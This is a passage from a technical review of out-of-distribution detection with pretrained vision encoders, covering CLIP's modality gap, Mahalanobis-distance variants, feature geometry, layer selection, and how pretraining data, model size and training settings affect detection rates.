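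The gap also makes an image's raw similarity to a class name unreliable. The text vector of class j is g + rⱼ, where g is the mean of all the class vectors and rⱼ is the remainder. The similarity of an image z to that class is then z·g + z·rⱼ. The first term is the same for every class and reflects how close the image lies to the class names in general, so an outlier can have a high similarity to "dog" without looking much like a dog. *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (Wang, Riddell and colleagues, 2025) shows outlier photographs from iNaturalist that lie closer to ImageNet class names than ImageNet photographs do.

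Adding the same number to every similarity doesn't change the softmax, so MCM cancels z·g. This probably explains much of its advantage over the highest raw similarity.

Wang and colleagues propose using the average image features of each known class alongside its name. They compute the MCM formula once with these averages and once with the class names, then average the two scores. On 100 ImageNet classes with four outlier datasets, AUROC rose from 94.5% to 95.8%, and the share of outliers accepted fell from 32.6% to 24.2%. They attribute the improvement to reducing the effect of the gap between image and text features. But the averages also contain information from the training images that the names lack, so the experiment can't show how much the gap itself hurt detection.

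In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that better wording can't remove the gap. They prove that the class vectors that best classify a set of labelled images must be combinations of the image vectors. If a text vector's projection onto the space spanned by those image vectors has length p, its squared distance from the best class vector is at least 2(1 − p), or 0.4 when p = 0.8.

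The proof is less damaging to text-based detection than it sounds. Vectors from the base-size CLIP model have 512 dimensions, and a few thousand varied images will normally span all of them, which makes p equal to 1 and the lower bound zero. Even when p is smaller, the part of a text vector outside the image space adds nothing to the vector's similarity with any image in that space, so it can't by itself put the images in the wrong order.

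Hu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that text vectors can be improved. Their detector starts with NegLabel's text vectors and adjusts them as unlabelled test images arrive, using NegLabel's score to decide which images are probably known and which are probably outliers. With ImageNet-1K as the known data, it reached an average AUROC of 97.8%, about one percentage point above AdaNeg, an earlier method that also learns from test images.

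Both detectors learn from the outliers they are tested on, so their scores aren't directly comparable with MCM's. This kind of learning can also make detection worse. In *OODD*, adding a store of test-image features to MCM raised AUROC from 94.6% to 99.4% on iNaturalist but lowered it from 89.8% to 87.1% on Places.

### SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and automatically chosen names

In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) tested image distances on the original CLIP and two recent successors, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, all at the base size. The SigLIP family replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair. Their detector is a Mahalanobis score that drops the directions in which known images vary least around their class means. The table gives the detector's AUROC, and MIDOG contains microscope images of tumours.

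| Encoder | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-100, near | MIDOG, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8% | 82.5% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 73.6% | 90.5% | 87.4% | 81.8% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 75.9% | 90.6% | 84.8% | 88.1% |

The two newer encoders scored 8 to 10 points higher than the original CLIP with ImageNet-1K as the known data, but the original CLIP beat one of them on CIFAR-100 and both on MIDOG. Dropping directions improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis score by only 2 to 3 points on the ImageNet near-OOD sets. Plain Euclidean distance to the class means was much worse, at 56.3% for SigLIP 2.

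Bolluyt and Comaniciu's classification results show where a text-based novelty score would struggle, though they didn't test one. The known classes in MIDOG are dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and background tissue. When they classified the images by class name, they got 22% to 31% right, no better than guessing among three classes. When they used class means and covariances from the image features, they got over 80% right. If the text encoder can't connect the names with the images, the known images are a better reference than the names.

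For ordinary photographs and a small encoder, text still seems to have the advantage. *ClusterMine* uses the known images to choose class names, so the user doesn't have to supply any. It sorts the images into about 4,000 clusters, matches each image to the closest of roughly 79,000 WordNet words, and labels each cluster with its most common word. These labels serve as the known names, and the remaining WordNet words serve as outlier names.

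With the original base-size CLIP, this method reached 80.3% on the ImageNet near-OOD sets and 89.6% on the far-OOD sets. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's image distance scored 65.8% and 82.5% on the same benchmark, although the two papers' set-ups may differ in other ways. With ViT-H, the method reached 92.9% on NINCO and 91.5% on ImageNet-OOD, above every score in the earlier ViT-H table. It beat MCM and NegLabel on all 12 encoders that Adaloglou and colleagues tried. With the base-size model, AdaNeg scored much higher on the far-OOD sets (96.4%) but lower on the near-OOD sets (76.7%), even though it learns from the test images.

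## Which properties of a feature space make distances work?

So far, "better features" has only meant features that give better detection scores. Classification accuracy is a poor guide to those scores, as the comparison of BiT with ViT-B showed. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) confirms this in a larger comparison, which applied the same Mahalanobis score to 22 pretrained transformers with ImageNet-1K as the known data. A large ViT and a base-size DeiT3, a successor to DeiT, classified ImageNet almost equally well (83.6% and 83.5%). At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detector accepted 25.3% of outliers with the ViT's features and 43.3% with DeiT3's.

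These figures are averages over five outlier sets (NINCO, SSB-hard, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist plants and textures). The 22 encoders came from seven families: ViT, DeiT3, CLIP, DINOv2, and three that had learned by predicting hidden parts of images (BEiT v2, MAE and EVA-02). Seventeen had also trained on the ImageNet-1K labels. The share of outliers accepted ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% across the encoders. Janiak and colleagues tried to explain this range by the geometry of the known images' features, which a user can measure without outliers.

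### High- and low-variance directions

Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second. The point (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1. The point (0, 1) is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.04 = 25. A small deviation in a direction where the class hardly varies can therefore outweigh a larger one in a direction where it varies more.

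The same decomposition works in any number of dimensions. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and the score is a sum over them:

d(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ

Here aᵢ is the image's deviation from the nearest class mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. If the features are Gaussian, each term averages about 1 for a known image, whether the variance is large or small. With 768 directions, the total averages about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An outlier whose terms are twice their usual size in 20 directions raises the total by only 20, or about half a standard deviation, which is hard to detect.

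*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100. The distance terms for CIFAR-10 outliers were clearly larger than those for known images in the 120 highest-variance directions, but about the same in the rest. These uninformative directions contributed so much to the total distance that AUROC was only 75.0%.

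Low-variance directions can still help detect unusual images, even when they are of little use for telling the known classes apart. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a classifier using the 9 highest-variance directions of a 512-dimensional feature space was right 94.1% of the time, while one using the other 503 was right only 20.5% of the time. Yet outliers varied more than known images in many of those 503 directions.

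Janiak and colleagues tested which directions matter by recomputing the score with only the K highest-variance directions, then with only the K lowest. Some encoders came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, others needed most of the spectrum, and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best mainly with the low-variance directions. They also measured how much more each direction added to the score, on average, for outliers than for known images. A large difference didn't guarantee good detection, because an average doesn't show how much the scores vary from image to image.

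Given these results, it is risky to discard directions by a fixed rule. Bolluyt and Comaniciu keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over a long tail of directions. Their rule can be applied without any outliers, but it therefore gives no way to check whether the discarded directions would have revealed any.

### How many images the covariance needs

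A covariance matrix for 768 features has about 295,000 separate entries, and the detector has to estimate them all from the known images. With too few images, the estimate fits the training vectors too closely, so new images of the known classes look novel.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, demonstrated the problem by drawing training and test vectors from the same Gaussian distribution. If a detector estimates the mean and covariance from n vectors with d features, the squared distance averages d for the training vectors. For new vectors from the same distribution, standard theory gives an average of

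d(n + 1) / (n − d − 2)

With 5,000 training vectors, as in one CIFAR-10 class, and 2,000 features, as in a large convolutional network, the average for new vectors is 1.67 times as large.

Maciejewski and colleagues then created outliers by shifting the mean by 8 units, in a space where every feature had a variance of 1. With 5,000 training vectors, the distances of outliers and ordinary test vectors overlapped almost completely, and adding training vectors separated them better. With a shift of 32 units, the estimation error no longer mattered. They conclude that poor covariance estimates mainly harm near-OOD detection.

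A harsher test used two known classes with 1,000 training vectors each, again with 2,000 features. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, stayed above 80%. But once the detector has estimated two class means, 2,000 vectors leave at most 1,998 independent deviations, fewer than the number of features, so the covariance matrix has no true inverse and an uncorrected Mahalanobis score is unsuitable.

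For ImageNet-1K, by contrast, a covariance estimated from all 1.2 million training images inflates the distances of new images by less than 0.1% by the same formula, when there are 768 features. A separate covariance for each class, estimated from about 1,200 images, would make those distances about 2.8 times as large. This is a strong reason to share one covariance among the classes. It also means a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the large differences between the encoders that Janiak and colleagues tested.

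Smaller datasets need a correction. The usual one, shrinkage, mixes the estimated covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

S′ = (1 − α)S + αtI

Here t is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. In the two-dimensional example, t is 2.02, so α = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.04 to about 3.80 and 0.24. The squared distance of (0, 1) falls from 25 to 4.2, while the squared distance of (2, 0) hardly changes.

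*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a study of text, describes the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses the shrinkage weight α that minimises the expected error of the covariance estimate. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses the same method on features from an object detector. The method needs no example outliers to choose α, but the most accurate covariance estimate doesn't necessarily give the best detection.

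### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis score, which did well on CLIP features in the previous section, to correct for the uninformative directions. It subtracts a background distance, measured to all the known data together.

Extending the two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction does. Suppose two equally large classes have means (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and each has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second. All the known data together then have a variance of 20 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second.

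| Point | Mahalanobis | Background | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (4, 1) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The point (4, 1) is the most novel by the ordinary score. By the relative score, it is no more novel than a class mean, because the classes don't differ along the second axis, and the point between the classes is the most novel. The relative score is better if the second axis contains only noise, but if outliers differ from the known data along that axis, the subtraction removes the evidence that they are novel.

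For the CIFAR-100 network with 120 informative directions, the relative score raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. MSP, the usual baseline, reached 80.1% on the same kind of network, so the correction mostly brought a poor distance score up to the baseline's level. The improvement was larger with frozen pretrained encoders (see the table for AUROC).

| Encoder | Known data and outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
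|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, frozen | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT-B, frozen | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| CLIP, frozen | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| CLIP, frozen | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 91.2% |

After fine-tuning, the correction slightly lowers the ViT's score. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the correction to cancel. Fine-tuning also achieves much more. On the harder pair it raises the ordinary score by 27 points, while the correction adds 13 to the frozen encoder. (The 99.9% looks high beside the 98.4% that Fort and colleagues found for a fine-tuned ViT-B on the same pair.)

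The larger comparison by Janiak and colleagues supports this pattern. For the 17 encoders that had trained on the ImageNet-1K labels, the relative score lowered the share of accepted outliers by an average of only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised the share for six of them. For the other five encoders, the average reduction was 9.1 points. The share fell from 56.5% to 36.7% for an EVA-02 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, and from 53.2% to 39.8% for a ViT pretrained on the same dataset.

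DINOv2 is a clear exception. It wasn't trained on the ImageNet-1K labels either, but the correction raised its share from 33.8% to 41.4%. Applying the correction to every frozen encoder would therefore make one of the best ones considerably worse. DINOv2 may distinguish outliers in directions that the known classes share, as in the second row of the two-dimensional example, but Janiak and colleagues didn't test this.

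### Feature length

Even with enough images, the Gaussian assumption may be wrong. If a class is Gaussian in a high-dimensional space, the squared lengths of its vectors should lie close to ‖μⱼ‖² plus the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that lengths varied far more than this within and between classes in many encoders, including SwinV2, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image.

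With SwinV2, novelty scores rose with vector length, whether the image was known or novel. Many outliers had short vectors, and the detector accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as known. The link between length and score also explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept a plain black square as a known image. An image with so little in it activates the network only weakly, which produces a short vector.

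Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before estimating the means and covariance, and scales the vectors of test images in the same way. Sun and colleagues had already done this for the kNN score, and Sehwag and colleagues for encoders trained with normalised vectors. Müller and Hein applied it to existing encoders trained in other ways. For SwinV2, it reduced the share of NINCO images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also made the classes' variances more alike, which makes a shared covariance more appropriate.

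They tested 44 encoders with ImageNet-1K as the known data and the same five outlier sets as Janiak and colleagues. The average share of outliers accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the encoders improved. One ResNet-50 went from 95.5% to 44.5%, which accounts for more than a percentage point of the average improvement. Scaling the vectors also improved the relative score, but by less, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

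Two of the three encoders that got worse with normalisation were ViTs trained with augreg, a combination of augmentation and regularisation. The base-size one went from 25.7% to 28.3%. Its vector lengths already roughly matched a Gaussian model's predictions, so normalisation had little to correct and discarded whatever useful information the lengths contained.

Müller and Hein also changed the lengths of the outliers' vectors while keeping their directions fixed. Detection improved when the vectors were longer and worsened when they were shorter. Length therefore directly affects detection with the ordinary score. The experiment doesn't show how much of normalisation's benefit comes from removing this effect and how much comes from a better covariance estimate.

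*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) extends Mahalanobis++ by also using the variance of an image's distances to all the class means. An image from a known class tends to lie close to one mean and far from the rest, which gives a high variance, while an outlier is more often far from all of them. Kim and Yoon report better detection than earlier Mahalanobis methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

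Their theoretical argument assumes that the class means are all equally far apart. This arrangement needs at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes, and a ViT-B has 768, so they expect a weaker effect in that model. The argument also assumes that every known image lies closer to its own class mean than to any other, which isn't true of real classifiers.

### Local dimension and the slope of the spectrum

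Janiak and colleagues use the product of two quantities, computed from the known features, to predict how well a Mahalanobis detector works.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data occupy around a given point. If rⱼ is the distance from a feature vector z to its j-th nearest neighbour, then

LID(z) = −[ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

with the sum running from j = 1 to k. In a space with many dimensions, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so a point's neighbours are nearly all about equally far away. Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged over the known images. The average is written m.

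The other quantity describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. They sort the variances from largest to smallest and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i

A slope s of −0.01 means that each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so the variance falls by a factor of more than 2,000 over 768 directions. The steeper the slope, the more the Mahalanobis score magnifies deviations in the last directions relative to those in the first.

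Across the encoders, detection tended to be better when the product m|s| was lower. Janiak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Detection needs very compact classes if the data occupy few local directions, but the classes can be looser if the data occupy many, because an outlier then has more ways to stand out. This explanation doesn't fit the product very well, because with LID held constant, a lower product means a flatter spectrum, not a more compact class. Shrinking a class evenly in all directions would leave the slope unchanged. The two-dimensional example suggests a simpler explanation, that a flat spectrum gives no direction an extreme weight.

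They also used the product to adjust the features of an existing encoder. Radial scaling replaces each vector z with

z / ‖z‖^β

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1 − β). At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 every vector has length one, as in Mahalanobis++. At β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 9 become 2 and 3, and at β = −1 they become 16 and 81. The program computes the product for values of β between −2 and 2, then chooses the most pronounced peak or dip of the curve. This uses only known images.

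The table shows the average share of outliers accepted across the five outlier sets and twelve encoders trained on the ImageNet-1K labels.

| Score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
| kNN | 40.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 36.0% |
| Mahalanobis, radial scaling | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 36.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, radial scaling | 35.8% |

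Replacing MSP with the ordinary Mahalanobis score lowers the figure by 15.5 points. Scaling features to unit length lowers it by another 1.2 points, and radial scaling by a further 0.7. Müller and Hein found a much larger reduction from unit length, 7.6 points, with a wider range of architectures. With the ordinary score, radial scaling beat both fixed settings for seven of the twelve encoders, but on a longer list of 21 encoders its advantage over unit length was only 0.4 points (37.2% against 37.6%). The choice of encoder matters far more, with the ordinary Mahalanobis figure ranging from 25.3% to 45.7% even among the twelve.

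### Does the geometry cause the difference?

A correlation across 22 encoders doesn't show that a low product causes good detection. The encoders differ in size, training task, pretraining data and fine-tuning, any of which could affect both the geometry and the detection rate. Several also belong to the same family, so they are not 22 independent cases.

Radial scaling is closer to a proper experiment because it changes the features and keeps the encoder fixed. But it changes the local dimension, the spectrum and the lengths all at once. Also, Janiak and colleagues' rule for choosing β picks the value that gives the highest product for most individual encoders, even though a lower product goes with better detection across encoders. As they point out, a relationship across encoders needn't hold within one, but for the same reason the success of radial scaling can't confirm the correlation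 across encoders.

They also offer a more detailed mechanism. The Mahalanobis score is the product of the squared Euclidean distance to the class mean (size) and the average inverse variance in the direction of the deviation (stretch). In the first example, (2, 0) has a size of 4 and a stretch of 0.25, while (0, 1) has a size of 1 and a stretch of 25. If size and stretch vary widely among known images, their scores may vary widely too. The threshold has to be high enough to accept 95% of known images, so widely spread scores could raise it and let more outliers pass.

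To test the mechanism, Janiak and colleagues rotated the deviations at random, which left their size unchanged but greatly altered how much the stretch varied. Changing the variances had a similarly large effect, and giving every image the same mix of directions removed the variation completely. These interventions show what makes scores vary among known images. The results largely follow from the formula, though, and Janiak and colleagues don't report whether the interventions changed the share of outliers accepted.

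The geometry measures are also only loosely related to the variation in scores. For each encoder, a fitted formula used local dimension, slope and the curvature of the spectrum to predict how the variation changes with β. The median rank correlation was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67 across encoders, so the formula worked well for some encoders and hardly at all for others.

A stronger test would change one property at a time and measure detection after each change. Ren and colleagues did something like this with simulated data, in which the means of the known data and the outliers differed in only one dimension. The ordinary score had an AUROC of 83.1%, and the relative score had 100%. This shows that uninformative directions can harm detection, but the simulation excluded cases where those directions reveal the outliers. For real encoders, the evidence of a direct effect is strongest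 for feature length. The product of local dimension and slope helps describe which encoders tend to work, but a causal effect is still unproven.

### What earlier layers contribute

All these measurements use features from the end of the network, where training may have removed details that earlier layers still contain. Lee and colleagues combined features from several layers, but most later work uses only the last layer before the classifier.

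*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses features from the earlier layers of pretrained transformers. It computes a weight for each layer, combines the layers' features using these weights, and measures the Mahalanobis distance in the combined space. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods both with and without fine-tuning, including when some known classes have far fewer images than others. *TrustMix* (2026) also found that intermediate features improved the Mahalanobis signal in deeper networks.

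An earlier layer used alone is rarely better than the last. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested single layers and combinations in seven kinds of encoder, using MSP and MCM scores instead of Mahalanobis distances. Most encoders did best with the last layer. Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP considerably but made little difference to ViTs trained with labels. CLIP's layers differed more from one another while still tending to agree on the predicted class, so they could add information without contradicting the final layer.

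Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the combination whose scores on known images were most concentrated, a choice that again requires no outliers. With a base-size CLIP model and ImageNet-1K as the known data, this reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 42.3% to 30.7%. The share fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a collection of scenes. Early layers respond to local patterns, which may explain the large improvement on textures.

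When layers have different scales, one of them can dominate the combined distance. *MM++* (2026) therefore scales each layer's features to length one before combining them, much as Mahalanobis++ does for the last layer. Concatenating four layers of 768 features each gives 3,072 dimensions, so estimating the covariance requires many known images.

Choosing the layers is harder than combining them. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined a detector that learns its layer weights from sample outliers. The detector gave the most weight to early layers for the tumour images in MIDOG, middle layers for another medical dataset, and late layers for ImageNet. Even with the same known data, different near-OOD samples produced different weights, so a detector tuned on one kind of outlier may rely on the wrong layers for another.

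## Does more pretraining data explain the gains?

A larger pretraining set usually has more labelled classes, and it often goes with a bigger model and different training settings. Any of these could improve the features even if the extra images did nothing. Pretraining on a larger labelled collection seems to help distance-based detection, but a bigger model can help just as much, and the wrong training settings can cancel much of the benefit. None of the comparisons below varies only the number of images.

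Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on NINCO with many encoders. They confirmed that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps, particularly with methods that use the features directly, such as distance-based ones. They also found that the type of pretraining has a strong effect, so dataset size can't fully explain the gains.

### Encoders from the same family

The study by Janiak and colleagues includes four pairs of encoders with the same design, model size and image resolution, but one encoder in each pair was trained on more images or more labels. All eight finished with training on the ImageNet-1K labels. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the usual threshold, averaged over the five outlier sets. The number before the arrow is for the encoder with less training data, and the number after it is for the one with more.

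| Family | What the extra training adds | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21K images and labels | 45.7% → 35.7% | 45.4% → 38.7% | 44.9% → 37.6% | 56.5% → 53.7% |
| DeiT3 | ImageNet-21K images and labels | 43.3% → 37.6% | 43.0% → 35.6% | 40.8% → 36.6% | 55.0% → 56.7% |
| CLIP | ImageNet-12K images and labels | 40.2% → 33.5% | 38.2% → 27.8% | 40.3% → 32.5% | 55.2% → 49.0% |
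| EVA-02 | ImageNet-21K labels only | 37.6% → 40.8% | 37.4% → 38.2% | 40.3% → 40.3% | 53.2% → 53.0% |

With the ordinary Mahalanobis score, the extra training lowers the figure by 10.0 points for ViT, 5.7 for DeiT3 and 6.7 for CLIP, but raises it by 3.2 for EVA-02. MSP improves by less than 2 points on average. Most of the benefit is therefore in the features, where a distance-based score can use it, and little of it appears in the classifier's probabilities. This agrees with Bitterwolf and colleagues' findings.

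The averages probably understate the gains. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in about a quarter of the texture images they sampled and in many SSB-hard images. A better encoder is more likely to recognise such an object, which the benchmark counts as an error. When they removed the contaminated images from a sample of Places, the share accepted by a ViT fell by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score and by 19.6 with MSP, so contamination makes the stronger detector's advantage look smaller. On NINCO, which they checked by hand, the extra training lowers the ordinary Mahalanobis figure by 15.2 points for ViT, 7.3 for DeiT3 and 9.7 for CLIP, but raises it by 0.6 for EVA-02.

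The ViT and DeiT3 pairs show that pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps, but they can't show why. ImageNet-21K has about eleven times as many images as ImageNet-1K and about twenty times as many classes. The encoders that used it also trained for longer, because they went through an additional stage. Their settings may also differ in ways that the published model names don't reveal. The DeiT3 gain also varies between versions of the model. Another base-size DeiT3 with the same pretraining data, but made for images of 384 × 384 pixels instead of 224 × 224, accepted 40.7% of outliers, so its improvement was less than half the one in the table.

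### More images or more labelled classes?

The CLIP pair is more informative because both encoders had already been trained on LAION-2B, which contains two billion captioned images. One of them was then trained on ImageNet-12K, a part of ImageNet-21K with about 12,000 classes, before the final training on ImageNet-1K. This added less than 1% to its number of training images, yet the share of outliers accepted fell by 6.7 points, or by 10.4 with unit-length features. If the number of images were what mattered, such a small addition should have made almost no difference. The most obvious other explanation is the labels, but the images themselves could also have helped, since ImageNet-12K is much closer in content to the known data, and perhaps to the outliers, than a random sample of the web.

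Both EVA-02 encoders learned to predict hidden parts of the same ImageNet-21K images, and they differ only in that one then trained on the labels of those images. Janiak and colleagues also tested a version of each encoder that never trained on ImageNet-1K labels, which gives four combinations of label training for the same pretraining images.

| Labels used after pretraining | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
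|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-21K | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 40.8% | 40.3% |

With the pretraining images held fixed, the ordinary score ranges over 19 points. The ImageNet-21K labels make it slightly worse, but they give the best result of the four with the relative score, and the final training on ImageNet-1K then loses that advantage. (The version without labels takes smaller images than the others, so its row is not strictly comparable.)

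BEiT v2, which learned from ImageNet-1K images without labels, follows a similar pattern. In a comparison by Janiak and colleagues, the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K had a higher ordinary Mahalanobis figure than the one fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K (43.6% against 40.2%) but a lower relative Mahalanobis figure (33.1% against 39.1%). More labelled classes seem to add useful information to the features, but the ordinary distance doesn't always benefit. Here the larger label set also brought new images, so the effect of the classes again can't be separated from that of the images.

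DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images, provides a rough check. With the ordinary score, it accepted 33.8% of outliers, while the ViT of about the same size trained on ImageNet-21K's 14 million labelled images accepted 35.7%. With the relative score, the ViT was ahead by 3.8 points. Ten times as many images therefore didn't give DINOv2 a clear advantage over an encoder trained with labels, although the two differ in almost every other respect.

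In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the number of classes and the number of images separately. In one set of experiments, they divided 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 ImageNet classes. In another, they kept 100 classes and varied the number of images per class from 100 to 700. They also varied the image resolution, augmentation and architecture, which gave 64 networks in all. They then tested how useful the features were for other datasets, such as flowers, birds and the NINCO classes, by training a linear classifier on each layer's frozen features.

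Harun and colleagues used three measures of how well the features transferred. The number of classes had the largest effect on two of them and resolution had the largest effect on the third, with augmentation second on all three. The ranking included the number of images only as part of the ratio of network weights to training images, which had a minor effect. They conclude that diverse training data, both between and within classes, produce features that transfer better.

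This is the cleanest evidence that classes matter more than images, but it doesn't test novelty detection. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the new classes can use distinctions that a distance to the known data would not capture. The networks were also small by current standards and trained on at most 100 classes, so the result may not extend to the step from 1,000 classes to 21,000.

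Harun and colleagues also found that the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered least. They take this as evidence that much of the reported advantage of transformers comes from larger datasets and stronger augmentation. Comparisons by Fort and colleagues and by Koner and colleagues seemed to favour transformers even with similar pretraining data, but they measured outlier detection and didn't hold the training settings fixed.

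### How much comes from model size?

Three of the ViTs on Janiak and colleagues' list differ mainly in size. All three were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and they take images of the same resolution.

| Score | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 51.0% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 41.6% | 38.7% | 28.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 44.9% | 37.6% | 26.9% |

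Going from the base model to the large one lowers the figure by 10 to 11 points whichever score is used, as much as the base-size ViT gained from ImageNet-21K. The gain from small to base depends more on the score. It is 15.3 points with the ordinary score but only 2.9 with unit-length features, largely because the small model accepted 70% of the texture images under the ordinary score.

Model size helps less in other families. At 384 × 384 pixels, the large DeiT3 accepted 36.6% of outliers and the base model 40.7%. A large version of the better CLIP encoder improved on the base version by 3.8 points, but with unit-length features the difference was only 0.7 points, even though the large version also uses higher-resolution images.

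DINOv3 offers a similar comparison for frozen encoders without labels. In experiments by Barkley and colleagues, the large model did far better than the small one on near-OOD images. The base model's published name shows that it was pretrained on a collection called LVD-1689M. If the small and large models were pretrained on the same collection as each other, the improvement came without additional pretraining data. The amount of data could still matter, because a large model may need a very large collection to make use of its size.

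Error rates can remain high even with a very large model and pretraining dataset. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that takes its outliers from within the ImageNet-1K validation set, reports the best of 21 detectors for each of eight encoders. Across these eight results, FPR@95 ranged from 64.4% for a 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 to 80.2% for a ResNet-50. The gap is less than 16 points, although the two encoders differ enormously in size and pretraining data.

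### The same data with different training settings

*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) provides the strongest evidence about training settings. It tested 296 vision transformers, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Of these, 222 came from a study that pretrained base-size ViTs on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K with many combinations of augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). The rest started from CLIP.

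For outliers, they used NINCO and a set of "unit tests" that Bitterwolf and colleagues had built. The unit tests are synthetic images, such as noise patterns, that a faulty camera might produce. They look nothing like photographs, so any usable detector ought to reject them.

On NINCO, the best encoders were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and accepted fewer than 30% of outliers with the Mahalanobis score. The pool contains many settings for each pretraining dataset, so an unlucky choice of settings can't explain the advantage over ImageNet-1K. One checkpoint accepted only 38.6% of outliers before any fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, and Müller and Hein say that no encoder trained only on ImageNet-1K got as low as about 40% with any detection method. These results are better evidence for the larger dataset than the pairs are, but they still can't separate the effect of more images from the effect of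 more classes. The networks also made 300 passes over their pretraining dataset, so those that used the larger one processed about eleven times as many images.

Training settings still made a large difference among the encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With the same data, architecture and model size, the share of NINCO images accepted under the Mahalanobis score ranged from 28.5% to 52.3%. The worst encoders were trained without augmentation, which few people would do in practice, but even with medium or strong augmentation the share ranged from 28.5% to 41.3%. That 12.8-point range is nearly as wide as the 15.2-point gap between Janiak and colleagues' two ViTs on the same outliers.

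The unit tests were even more sensitive. The table shows four encoders with the same augmentation and no dropout. They differ only in pretraining weight decay and fine-tuning learning rate.

| Weight decay | Learning rate | ImageNet-1K accuracy | NINCO accepted | Unit tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 84.4% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 83.9% | 33.5% | 52.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 84.0% | 33.5% | 50.9% |
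| 0.03 | 0.03 | 84.5% | 33.1% | 58.5% |

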